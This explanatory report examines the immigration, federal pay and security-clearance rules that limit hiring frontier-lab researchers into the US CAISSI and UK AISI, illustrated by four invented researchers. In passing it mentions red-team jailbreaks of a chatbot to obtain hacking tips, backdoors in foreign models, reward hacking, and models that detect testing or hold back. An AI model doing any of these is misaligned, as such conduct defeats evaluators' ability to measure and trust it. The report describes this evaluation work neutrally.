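# Citizenship and Security Vetting Barriers to Hiring AI Lab Researchers into Government AI Institutes

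## The institutes, the researchers they want and the tests between them

The United States and the United Kingdom each run a government institute that tests advanced AI systems for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both institutes need staff who understand the most capable models from the inside. Most of these people work at frontier labs, the few companies that build those models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The labs recruit worldwide, while governments recruit under tighter rules. They may have to turn down a foreign national, meaning anyone who is not a citizen of the hiring country, whatever their visa or residence status. They may also refuse or delay a citizen whose background worries security officials. These rules come from separate laws and policies on immigration, public employment, public spending and state secrets, so a researcher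 can meet one set of rules and fail another.

### CAISSI in the United States

The US institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its current name in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

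CAISSI tests models and helps industry write voluntary security standards for them, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The testing depends on voluntary agreements with developers. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, partly to look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later). In 2026 it assessed the model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on some evaluations.

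Six small teams do this work from offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists them as agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The frontier assessment team works with the labs to test models before release.

The White House has been increasing its oversight of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, described a looser arrangement in which CAISSI officials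 report informally to a White House office. CAISSI formally remains part of NIST, whose director is also running it for now because two CAISSI directors left within months of each other.

The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It called the division "tiny" but gave no staff count, and NIST's careers page doesn't give one either. The budget suggests a rough ceiling of fifty people, assuming each costs $200,000 a year with benefits and overheads and nothing is spent on computing. Staff on loan from another agency or paid from another budget would be additional.

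### AISI in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and was launched as the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

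AISI tests models before and after release, funds outside research and advises the British and allied governments. According to DSIT (2026), it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld the model from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published findings within six days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

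AISI has £66 million to spend each financial year, according to its *About* page. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, that is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's $10 million for the year and close to the eight-to-one ratio the Associated Press gave. The New York Times compared that $10 million with a British figure of £360 million, which must cover several years, given AISI's annual budget. The gap in annual funding is wide and will probably grow, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million.

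The New York Times put AISI's total staff at roughly 100 in May 2026. DSIT reported in July that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. The official figure is the better guide, and the whole institute must be larger than the newspaper's total.

### Why the institutes want people from the labs

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on the labs' goodwill. A company has more reason to cooperate with testers who find faults its own staff missed. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to expose their weaknesses. The team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot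 in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Davies told The New York Times that the companies try to fix such problems and report back.

The tests also require judgement that comes from working closely with models. CAISSI's agent security team looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Its frontier assessment team develops measures of partial progress on hard tasks. AISI studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Any competent person can run a published benchmark, but it is harder to tell whether a low score means the model lacks an ability, the model held back, or the testers made a mistake in the setup. People who have trained models have met these problems before.

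The institutes also lack inside knowledge of the labs. The New York Times reported that the labs do not tell AISI's researchers how they train and build their top models. A former lab employee cannot lawfully share an old employer's secrets, but can bring a general sense of how such companies work and where their testing is limited.

AISI has hired people from the labs into senior posts. Irving led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before taking a first government job as AISI's chief scientist, according to *Why I joined AISI*. Irving has since left that post. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, served as AISI's chief technology officer and became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI also recruits from universities, non-profit research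 groups and the intelligence agencies, so a rule that shuts out many lab researchers would weaken the institute but not leave it without staff.

Pay rules out some researchers before any legal test applies. AISI pays up to £145,000 a year for all but its most senior posts, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Shares can be another obstacle. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless say AISI has drawn top technical talent into government on lower salaries, which suggests that a fair number of researchers will accept the financial loss. For these researchers, the legal and security tests decide whether they can join.

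### Five questions behind "needs clearance"

People often say that a government post "needs clearance" when they mean any of five different things.

Immigration law determines whether a person may work in the country. Citizens always may, and so may permanent residents, who are foreign nationals with the right to live and work there indefinitely (green-card holders in the US). Other foreign nationals generally need a visa that permits the job. Some visas cover only one named employer, so the right to work at a lab does not always extend to a job elsewhere.

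Governments reserve some or all of their posts for their own citizens or for citizens of listed countries, so an institute may be unable to appoint a candidate who has every right to live and work in the country. CAISSI employs only US citizens. According to AISI's *Careers*, AISI can appoint people of almost any nationality to technical posts but holds non-technical staff to the ordinary civil service nationality rules. An applicant may therefore be eligible for a technical post at AISI but not a non-technical one.

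*May it pay them?* A legislature can forbid an agency to use public money to pay someone the agency could otherwise appoint. Congress does this in its annual appropriations acts, which bar agencies from paying many non-citizens as federal employees. This test covers only whether the institute may pay a researcher, not how much it can offer.

*Are they suitable for government employment?* A suitability check reviews whether a person's character and conduct fit public service. Passing it does not give access to secrets. The nearest UK equivalent is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). AISI requires this and a criminal record check before it appoints anyone.

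*May they see classified material?* A security clearance permits a person to receive classified information up to a stated level if the job requires it. The inquiry goes deeper than a suitability check because officials want to know whether anyone could put pressure on the person, for instance through relatives abroad. The question arises at both institutes because they work with national security agencies, but not for every post. AISI, for example, tells applicants that some of its roles need no national security vetting.

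A candidate can pass some of these tests and fail others, as one job advertisement shows. In July 2026 AISI sought an engineer to build secure computing systems for its researchers. The advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, was open to people of any nationality. It also required BPSS, expressed a strong preference for candidates eligible for the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), and made the appointment conditional on the Security Check (SC), a deeper form of vetting. For the SC, a candidate should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. An engineer who moved to the UK a year ago could meet the nationality rule, hold a valid visa and have a spotless record, but would normally still fail the residence requirement, whatever their nationality.

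A foreign researcher can also fail the appointment test for work that involves no secrets. NIST describes the evaluations that CAISSI leads as unclassified, yet CAISSI requires all its employees to be citizens. Conversely, many employees of private defence contractors hold a clearance but have no government appointment.

Advising a rejected candidate to "get cleared" is therefore often useless. Faster vetting would not help someone whom the law bars from appointment, nor would a looser nationality rule help someone who lacks the required years of residence.

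### Four researchers

Four invented researchers illustrate whom each rule affects. All have spent several years training and testing frontier models, have no criminal record and would take a government job if one were open to them. They differ in citizenship, residence and family ties.

The London researcher is a British citizen who has always lived in the UK and works at a frontier lab in London.

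The H-1B holder is an Indian citizen who works at a lab in San Francisco and does not have a green card. The H-1B is a temporary US visa for skilled workers, and the employer has to apply for it.

The green-card holder is a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence who also works at an American lab. This researcher can change employers without permission from the immigration authorities, but is not a US citizen.

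The Iranian-born American moved to the United States and became a citizen as an adult. This researcher works at an American lab and is in regular contact with parents and a brother in Iran.

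## US citizenship rules for appointment and pay

A non-citizen who applies for an ordinary federal job has to satisfy immigration law, an executive order on appointments and a congressional restriction on pay. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees hiring across the federal civil service, set out these requirements in 1999 in *Federal Employment of Non-Citizens Detailed Policy Information with Citations*. The rules let agencies hire non-citizens in a few cases, mostly permanent residents, but CAISI employs only citizens.

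### Permission to work

Immigration law applies to federal agencies as it does to private companies. In 2013, guidance on USAJOBS, the federal government's job site, listed both citizens and nationals among the people any employer may hire. Most nationals who are not citizens come from American Samoa, a Pacific territory whose people owe allegiance to the United States but do not become citizens at birth.

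NIST would have to file its own visa application before it could employ a researcher who holds an H-1B through a lab. For a researcher living abroad, it would have to start the visa process from the beginning. A determined employer can often get through this process, and the labs do so regularly. But a federal agency that obtained the visa would still face the executive order and the pay restriction.

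### The executive order of 1976

The competitive service is the ordinary federal civil service, which agencies fill under general hiring rules. For many years the Civil Service Commission, OPM's predecessor, kept non-citizens out of it by regulation. Five permanent residents challenged the regulation, and in June 1976 the Supreme Court held in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* that the Commission's general ban violated the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment, which limits how the federal government may deprive people of liberty or property.

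President Gerald Ford (1976), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House*, wrote that the Court struck down the ban because neither Congress nor the President had ordered the Commission to impose it. By the Court's reasoning, either might exclude non-citizens broadly from the civil service, so the ruling left them free to restore the ban.

Ford did so three months later, on 2 September 1976, by signing Executive Order 11935, which generally prohibits employing non-citizens in the competitive service. He wrote in a letter that keeping the long-standing policy was in the national interest, and that hiring non-citizens "precipitously", without first determining that the national interest called for it, would make the service less efficient. The letter contains no argument about espionage or protecting secrets.

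Ford urged Congress to take up the question and noted that many of its members had sponsored a complete ban, which would have gone further than his order. The prohibition still rests on the order, so a later President could narrow or revoke it without new legislation. It is now codified at 5 CFR 7.3, *Citizenship*, which allows only "a citizen or national of the United States" to enter a competitive examination or receive an appointment in the competitive service.

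### When no qualified citizen is available

The same rule allows OPM to make exceptions by authorising a non-citizen's appointment in a particular case if the efficiency of the service requires it, or on a temporary basis. A related regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, allows such appointments only in "rare cases" and only where no statute prohibits them.

According to USAJOBS, agencies may hire a non-citizen into a competitive service post when no qualified citizen is available. The agency then takes the post out of the competitive service for as long as the non-citizen holds it. It makes the appointment under Schedule A, a list of posts for which the usual examination is impracticable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted Service* rules include in that list posts filled by "aliens in the absence of qualified citizens". The agency needs prior approval from the Office of Personnel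 Management (OPM) unless OPM has delegated that authority to it. The employee does not acquire competitive status and cannot move to another competitive post, even by promotion, unless no qualified citizen is available for that post either.

NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which adds its own steps. A request goes first to the department's director of human resources. It must describe in detail the candidate's qualifications, the duties, the security level of the post and the recruitment effort, and explain why the agency rejected each of the other applicants. If the director approves, the department's security office considers the threat and the possible consequences. OPM makes the final decision.

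The department also keeps non-citizens out of posts with significant authority over its management. It defines management to include planning, policy formulation and supervision, so a non-citizen might be able to run evaluations at NIST but probably could not lead the team that runs them. The policy is undated, but it cites the citizenship rule by the number in use since 2001, so it was written after that number was adopted. The department may have revised it since.

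CAISI would find it hard to show that no qualified citizen was available. NIST's 2026 notice for a post in frontier assessment required at least four basic competencies and one year of specialised experience, which could consist of technical AI research or building software systems, together with work on a team. Many American engineers meet that standard. If "qualified" means meeting the minimum in the notice, a single competent citizen among the applicants would block the request, even if the foreign candidate had trained frontier models and the citizen had not. The exception suits a post so specialised that no citizen applies, but does little for an agency that wants the best person from a large field.

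### The pay restriction

Section 704 of the Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act for fiscal year 2026 separately restricts whom agencies may pay. It covers money appropriated "in this or any other Act", so it applies to NIST even though NIST is funded by a different appropriations act.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the restriction's text in January. It became law on 3 February as part of Public Law 119-75, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, but the restriction remains in force. On 2 September, President Trump signed a stopgap spending act that funds the government until 11 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The act continues funding "under the authority and conditions"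 of the 2026 acts, including the Financial Services act (Congressional Record, 2026).

Under section 704, an agency may pay an employee who works in the continental United States only if that person is:

- a US citizen;
- a permanent resident who is seeking citizenship;
- a refugee, or a person with asylum, who has filed a declaration of intention to become a permanent resident and then a citizen when eligible; or
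- a person who owes allegiance to the United States, such as someone from American Samoa.

Congress exempts people who were already federal employees when the act became law. It also exempts certain international broadcasters, temporary translators, emergency field staff for up to 60 days, and some foreign wildland firefighters for up to 120 days. None of these exemptions would help an agency hire an AI researcher from a private lab.

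Green card holders satisfy section 704 only if they are also seeking citizenship. Congress defines that phrase by reference to 8 U.S.C. 1324b, a provision against discrimination in hiring, which excludes permanent residents who fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. A recent immigrant who is not yet eligible therefore appears to qualify, but a researcher who has held a green card for fifteen years and chosen not to apply for citizenship does not.

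The employee proves their status with an affidavit. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum must submit it before they start work and update it as necessary. A false affidavit is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $4,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also sue to recover salary that an agency paid in breach of the section.

#### The former exception for allies

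Section 704 has no exception for nationals of allied countries. Congress used to provide one, and old guidance that mentions it is still online. The fiscal year 2000 version, which the Office of Personnel Management reproduced, exempted citizens of Ireland, Israel and the Philippines, as well as nationals of countries "allied with the United States in the current defense effort". Congress did not list those allied countries in the section or name an official to identify them. Defence treaties would have been an obvious guide, and under them Britain and Canada would have counted.

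Congress had probably removed the exception for allies by the end of 2009. A later USAJOBS list of the people agencies could pay did not mention allies, and it included an exemption for anyone who was a federal employee on 16 December 2009. That date fits an exemption for existing staff in an appropriations act passed that day.

The change also affected permanent residents. The earlier law allowed agencies to pay permanent residents from Cuba, Poland, the former Soviet Union and a few other places, but had no general category for permanent residents. The present law allows agencies to pay permanent residents from any country if they are seeking citizenship. A British engineer on a temporary visa may have been eligible for a federal salary in 2000 but is not eligible now. Most Chinese permanent residents were ineligible under the earlier law and are now eligible if they are seeking citizenship,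 although the earlier law did cover some Chinese nationals who qualified under a 1992 act for students.

Congress can also exempt a whole agency. For fiscal year 1999, it exempted the Department of Defense from all such bans on paying or employing non-citizens. The exemption did not cover NIST, which is outside that department.

#### The proposal for 2027

President Trump has asked Congress to tighten the restriction. Draft section 704 in the White House's *General Provisions Government-Wide* (2026), part of the budget proposal for fiscal year 2027, omits permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, which would leave only citizens and people who owe allegiance to the United States on the main list. Existing federal employees would keep their exemption.

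Congress had not adopted this wording when it passed the stopgap act, which preserved the 2026 conditions. If it did, NIST could no longer pay a newly recruited green-card holder as an employee in Washington or San Francisco, even with OPM's approval, because OPM can permit an appointment but cannot lift a spending restriction.

### The excepted service

Congress, the President or OPM can place federal posts in the excepted service, which is outside the competitive service and exempt from the citizenship bar in Executive Order 11935. Lawyers and chaplains across the government hold excepted posts, and USAJOBS gives the Federal Bureau of Investigation as an example of an agency outside the competitive hiring rules. The order also does not cover senior executives, who belong to a separate service.

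An agency filling an excepted post must still comply with immigration law, the pay restriction, and any citizenship requirement in its own legislation. It does not have to show that no qualified citizen is available, unless it uses the Schedule A entry for that situation. A permanent resident seeking citizenship can therefore compete for an excepted post on merit, if the agency's own policy allows it. An H-1B holder cannot receive a salary from appropriated funds in either the competitive or the excepted service.

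OPM can already bring more AI posts into the excepted service by placing them in Schedule A, if it finds that the usual examination is impracticable. Schedule A already covers temporary experts and fellowship or industry-exchange programmes, among others. These categories could let an agency avoid the executive-order bar, but they do not exempt a paid employee from section 704.

### Direct-hire authority

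NIST has advertised CAISI's posts under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the ordinary competition when candidates are scarce. Normally, officials rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Under direct hire, they refer every applicant who meets the minimum qualifications to the selecting official. This removes a slow stage of recruitment and lets the selecting official choose a strong machine-learning researcher who might have ranked poorly under a general scoring system.

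Direct hire does not by itself move a post into the excepted service. Another agency's notice for a cybersecurity specialist, posted on Glassdoor, shows the usual arrangement. The agency used direct-hire authority, which made recruitment faster, but the appointment was still "in the competitive service". The executive order therefore applied, and the agency accepted only citizens, nationals or people who owed allegiance to the United States.

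NIST justified its use of the authority by a "severe shortage of candidates". That finding lets NIST hire Americans quickly, but it does not by itself allow NIST to appoint a non-citizen, because an occupation can be short of candidates even when every vacancy attracts at least one qualified citizen.

### The job notices of December 2025 and 2026

From 4 to 29 December 2025, CAISSI, then called CAISI, accepted applications for an AI research scientist on its applied systems team. The post offered $120,579 to $195,200 a year in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, and required US citizenship. A job-board copy of the listing, NIST's *IT Specialist (AI)*, shows that NIST used direct-hire authority.

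A notice for the frontier assessment team followed on 3 February 2026 and closed on 23 February. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed pay of $121,785 to $197,200. Under the federal version of the notice, NIST could extend the appointment to as long as four years without another competition. It could also impose a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless officials certified in writing that keeping the employee advanced the public interest. A researcher leaving a permanent job at a lab would have to accept that uncertainty as well as a likely pay cut.

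The successful applicant also had to pass a drug test and meet the suitability standard for federal employment. Within 30 days of starting, and every year afterwards, they had to file a confidential financial disclosure report (Form OGE-450). A researcher who still owned shares in a former lab would normally have to report them. Men born after 1959 had to register with Selective Service, which keeps the list for a possible military draft. NIST did not list a security clearance as a condition of the post.

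NIST also used direct-hire authority for a 2026 cyber post, but with a much stricter condition. Applicants had to hold a current TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top secret material and to intelligence under special controls. NIST said the duties required "immediate access to classified intelligence". Even a lab researcher who had been a citizen from birth could not apply first and get the clearance later.

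The frontier assessment and cyber appointments were more likely in the competitive service than in the excepted service, though the notices do not state which. A four-year limit and a one-year trial period would fit a time-limited post in the competitive service, and direct hire normally leads to competitive-service appointments. By 30 September 2026, none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring.

### How CAISSI's rule compares with the law

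On CAISSI's careers page, NIST states, "Employment at CAISSI requires U.S. citizenship." It mentions no exceptions and gives no legal basis. Read literally, the rule excludes people from American Samoa who are U.S. nationals but not citizens, though they are eligible for the competitive service and federal pay.

The statutes described here do not require a rule this absolute. Section 704 allows NIST to pay a permanent resident who is seeking citizenship. OPM warns that an agency's own legislation can add a citizenship requirement, but NIST cites no such law for CAISSI.

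The type of appointment explains most of the citizenship rule. If CAISI's posts are in the competitive service, Executive Order 11935 excludes nearly all foreign applicants. But the rule is stricter than the order, which allows US nationals who aren't citizens and exceptions that OPM approves. Department of Commerce policy doesn't explain the difference either, since it includes a procedure for employing non-citizens.

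That leaves two plausible explanations. NIST may have reduced the competitive-service rule to a short warning, leaving out exceptions that would rarely help applicants. Or its managers may have decided to employ only citizens, perhaps because CAISI works closely with the intelligence agencies and clearances normally require citizenship. No published source confirms either explanation. The second would fit the cyber post better than the frontier assessment post, for which NIST listed no clearance.

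NIST could not open competitive-service posts to green-card holders just by dropping a policy of its own. That would also require getting OPM's approval for individual appointments or moving the posts into the excepted service. Hiring researchers on temporary visas would require Congress to change the pay restriction or exempt CAISI from it.

### The four researchers

The table shows how the rules in force in early December 2026 apply to the four invented researchers if each is hired into a paid post in Washington or San Francisco.

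| Researcher | Permission to work | Competitive service | Federal pay | CAISSI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London researcher | Needs a visa | Ineligible without an OPM exception | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| H-1B holder | Needs a new application by NIST | Ineligible without an OPM exception | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| Green-card holder | Eligible | Ineligible without an OPM exception | Eligible if seeking citizenship | Ineligible |
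| Iranian-born American | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

The pay restriction makes the possible Office of Personnel Management (OPM) exception useless to the London researcher, and British nationality no longer helps because the exception for allies is gone. However, Section 704 covers only posts in the continental United States, and a regulation that OPM quoted in 1999 lets agencies recruit non-citizens abroad for overseas posts. A federal job in London might therefore be lawful, but CAISSI has no office there, and its citizenship rule has no exception for overseas staff.

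The H-1B holder lives near CAISSI's San Francisco office and may do very similar work for a lab. NIST could apply for a visa to employ this researcher and still be unable to pay them, even in an excepted post. Both the law and CAISSI's rule remain obstacles until the researcher gets a green card, which can take many years for an Indian citizen.

The Iranian-born American meets every citizenship requirement, because Executive Order 11935, section 704 and CAISSI's rule all treat naturalised citizens the same as citizens from birth. Relatives in Iran do not affect eligibility at this stage, though they may matter a great deal in a clearance investigation. This researcher could have applied for the frontier assessment post in February 2026, but could have applied for the cyber post only if they already held the required clearance.

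CAISSI's rule excludes the green-card holder from both excepted and competitive-service posts, but current law does not. An agency with a suitable excepted post could appoint and pay this researcher if they were seeking citizenship and signed the affidavit. Chinese nationality would not prevent this under the executive order or section 704, although the agency's security officials might still object. For a competitive-service post at NIST, the researcher would need approval from the department and OPM, and the request would probably fail if a qualified citizen had applied. If Congress adopts the President's wording for section 704, the law will also bar the researcher from a federal salary.

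## US security clearances

Of the four invented researchers, only the Iranian-born American meets CAISSI's citizenship rule. Some of the centre's work also requires a security clearance, which an agency grants only after investigating the person's history, relatives and finances. Clearances have mattered more to AI testing since June 2026, when President Trump ordered national security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.

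### Secret, Top Secret and compartmented information

US officials classify information by the harm its release could do. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, information is Secret if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if they could reasonably expect "exceptionally grave damage". A Top Secret clearance also covers Secret material, but people with any clearance may see only the classified information they need for their work, a condition called need-to-know.

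*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI, describes sensitive compartmented information (SCI) as a subset of classified information that staff must handle within formal access control systems. A person needs a further review and approval to see it. "TS/SCI" in a job notice means a Top Secret clearance plus this extra approval, not a clearance level above Top Secret.

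A clearance is also separate from a suitability check, and the difference affects an applicant's rights. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), which set the general rules for clearances, keeps the two decisions separate. An agency that refuses a clearance must normally explain why in writing, as far as national security permits, and let the applicant see documents and reply. The applicant can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The order requires none of these steps if the agency withdraws a conditional job offer because of suitability or for any other reason besides a refused clearance.

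Agencies can also designate a post as "sensitive" because its holder could seriously harm national security, even without access to classified information. Officials judge candidates for these posts by the same guidelines as candidates for a clearance, so applicants may be asked about relatives abroad even if the job notice doesn't mention classified information.

### From job offer to continuous vetting

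Researchers cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An agency has to sponsor them, usually after making a conditional job offer, and may do so only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". It must also keep the number of cleared people to the minimum its work requires. Proposals to clear a reserve corps of AI experts before a crisis would have to satisfy these rules or change them. The government pays for the process, and a first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

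The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Anyone who receives access must also consent to let investigators obtain bank, credit and foreign travel records in certain circumstances, such as signs of unexplained wealth. That consent lasts while the person has access and for three years afterwards.

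Investigators then check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does more of this work than any other agency. For deeper investigations, staff interview the applicant and their family, friends, neighbours, employers and colleagues.

Specialists called adjudicators make the decision, using the 13 guidelines in *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the role responsible for clearance policy across the government. The guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, finances, alcohol and criminal conduct. Adjudicators weigh favourable and unfavourable facts about the whole person rather than adding up points, though one serious problem can be enough for a refusal. They must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", which in practice means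 against the applicant. If they have a serious concern but think the agency can manage the risk, they may recommend approval with an exception.

Some lesser-known guidelines could affect people from AI labs. Unexplained wealth is a concern, but an applicant can address it by showing that the money came from a legal source, such as the sale of company shares. Releasing an employer's proprietary information without permission also counts against an applicant. A researcher who leaked a lab's plans to a journalist might have trouble getting a clearance even if the leak involved no government secrets.

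People who hold clearances can later lose them. Clinton's order required periodic reinvestigations, and the government now uses continuous vetting, in which automated record checks raise alerts about clearance holders. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about how DCSA handles these alerts, and that the agency is collecting more information on how staff manage and resolve them. The government is still rebuilding the wider system under the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress that, as of January 2025, officials had not finished reducing the five levels of investigation to three.

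### The citizenship rule and limited access

President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 restricts clearances to US citizens. This rule is separate from President Ford's order on civil service appointments and Congress's restriction on pay, and it covers more people because it defines "employee" to include contractors, consultants and grant recipients. A foreign national who can't join an agency therefore can't get a normal clearance by working for one of its contractors.

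Clinton allowed agencies to give some non-citizens limited access to classified information, under what is now usually called a limited access authorisation. The agency must have "compelling reasons" connected with its mission, and the person must have special expertise. Investigators must also be able to properly examine the previous ten years of the person's life. Access covers only a specific programme, project, contract or grant.

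A foreign citizen may receive classified information only up to the level that the US government has decided it can release to their country of citizenship. Only the head of the agency or its senior security official can make an exception, and only to further "substantial national security interests".

These conditions affect the three foreign researchers very differently:

- The London researcher has the best prospects, since the United States shares a great deal of classified information with Britain and can ask British authorities for help in checking a life spent entirely in the UK.
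- The H-1B holder could receive only material at a level releasable to India. If this researcher arrived in the United States less than ten years ago, investigators would also have to check the earlier years in India.
- The green-card holder has little chance. Permanent residence doesn't raise the ceiling, which depends on citizenship, and the United States releases very little classified information to China.

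The order does not require agencies to publish how many people receive limited access. Its conditions show that Clinton meant it for individual specialists on particular projects, and an agency could not use it to staff a whole testing team. The pay restriction would still apply to anyone granted limited access, so the agency would need a lawful way to use the person's work other than ordinary paid employment.

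### Foreign relatives, property and passports

Most lab researchers who are citizens can apply for a clearance, but many have parents abroad, foreign colleagues or a second passport. None of these automatically disqualifies an applicant. Under Guideline B of SEAD 4, on foreign influence, contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague counts against an applicant only if it creates a "heightened risk" of pressure, manipulation or exploitation.

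Adjudicators give great weight to the country where an applicant's relative lives. They consider whether its government is known to target Americans for secrets and whether the country is associated with terrorism. A mother in Canada would normally cause less concern than a mother in China. Adjudicators also look at the people an applicant lives with, whatever their citizenship.

An applicant can answer these concerns in several ways. The relatives' jobs and location may make it unlikely that the applicant would have to choose between them and the United States. Contact may be too casual and infrequent to matter. The applicant may also have such "deep and longstanding" ties to the United States that adjudicators can expect the applicant to put its interests first. Promptly reporting foreign contacts, requests and threats also helps, where an agency requires it.

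Guideline B also covers substantial property and investments abroad, including a stake in a foreign-owned business. A house in Mumbai or shares in a French AI company could give someone a way to influence the owner. Adjudicators may set the concern aside if the asset is too small or routine to create a conflict of interest or give anyone leverage over the owner.

Guideline C covers foreign preference, meaning conduct that suggests a person favours another country over the United States. Holding a second citizenship, or using the rights that come with it, does not disqualify an American unless there is an actual conflict with US interests or an attempt to hide something. Failing to disclose a foreign passport when required, or using one instead of a US passport to enter or leave the United States, is more likely to cause problems. Adjudicators are less concerned about citizenship acquired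 at birth or through parents, provided there is no sign of foreign preference.

#### The Iranian-born American

For the hypothetical Iranian-born researcher, the main concern would be the parents and brother in Iran, which the United States has long listed as a state sponsor of terrorism. The researcher speaks to them regularly and so could not describe the contact as casual and infrequent.

The relatives' work would matter. A retired teacher and a brother who repairs cars would be easier to explain than a brother in a government ministry or the armed forces. But Iranian officials could also threaten people in ordinary jobs, and Guideline B is meant to address that kind of pressure.

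The researcher's best argument would be their ties to the United States, such as fifteen years in the country, an American spouse, children at school and a settled career. A recently naturalized citizen whose close family all lived in Iran would have a much weaker case. Iranian citizenship from birth should be a smaller problem, as long as the researcher reports any Iranian passport when required. An inherited flat in Tehran would raise a further question about foreign property.

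The outcome is hard to predict. The guidelines forbid discrimination based on national origin, and no rule excludes people born in Iran. But adjudicators must resolve doubts against the applicant, and the main doubt about this researcher comes from where their relatives live, so good conduct can't remove it. An agency could refuse a clearance without finding that the researcher had done anything wrong.

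### Past drug use

Drug use may affect more lab researchers than second passports do. Under Guideline H, any misuse of a controlled substance, as defined by federal law, can raise a concern. Most states have legalised marijuana in at least some circumstances, and a few have legalised certain psychedelics, but drug use that is legal under state law can still raise a concern for a federal clearance.

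The guideline does not require a fixed number of drug-free years. Adjudicators may discount use that was long ago, infrequent or unlikely to happen again. Applicants can also reduce concern about past use by admitting it, showing a pattern of abstinence and signing a statement that they will abstain and that they could lose their clearance for any future use. However, a law called the Bond Amendment bars agencies from clearing current unlawful drug users and addicts. Adjudicators can also count an applicant's stated intention to keep using drugs as a reason to refuse clearance.

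Lying about old drug use is usually worse for an applicant than admitting it. Deliberately omitting relevant facts from the questionnaire is a separate concern under Guideline E (personal conduct), and refusing to answer investigators truthfully will normally lead to denial of the clearance.

Agencies apply the drug rules unevenly. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others may overlook use from several years ago. Some may grant waivers to people they badly need, but seemingly without consistent standards. The institute warned that this could disqualify or discourage people in places such as Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. Researchers may not apply if they can't tell how an agency will treat an honest answer.

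### How long a clearance takes

In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI estimated that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with SCI access takes at least six months and often closer to a year or more.

Official figures differ because they measure different parts of the process and different groups of applicants. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, covers investigations alone. *DCSA Processing Times*, Jones's post on a job-board blog, compares the council's government-wide figures for the complete process. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) relays DCSA's figures for industry (people who work for contractors). A later ClearanceJobs article, undated but apparently from the summer of 2026, has newer industry figures.

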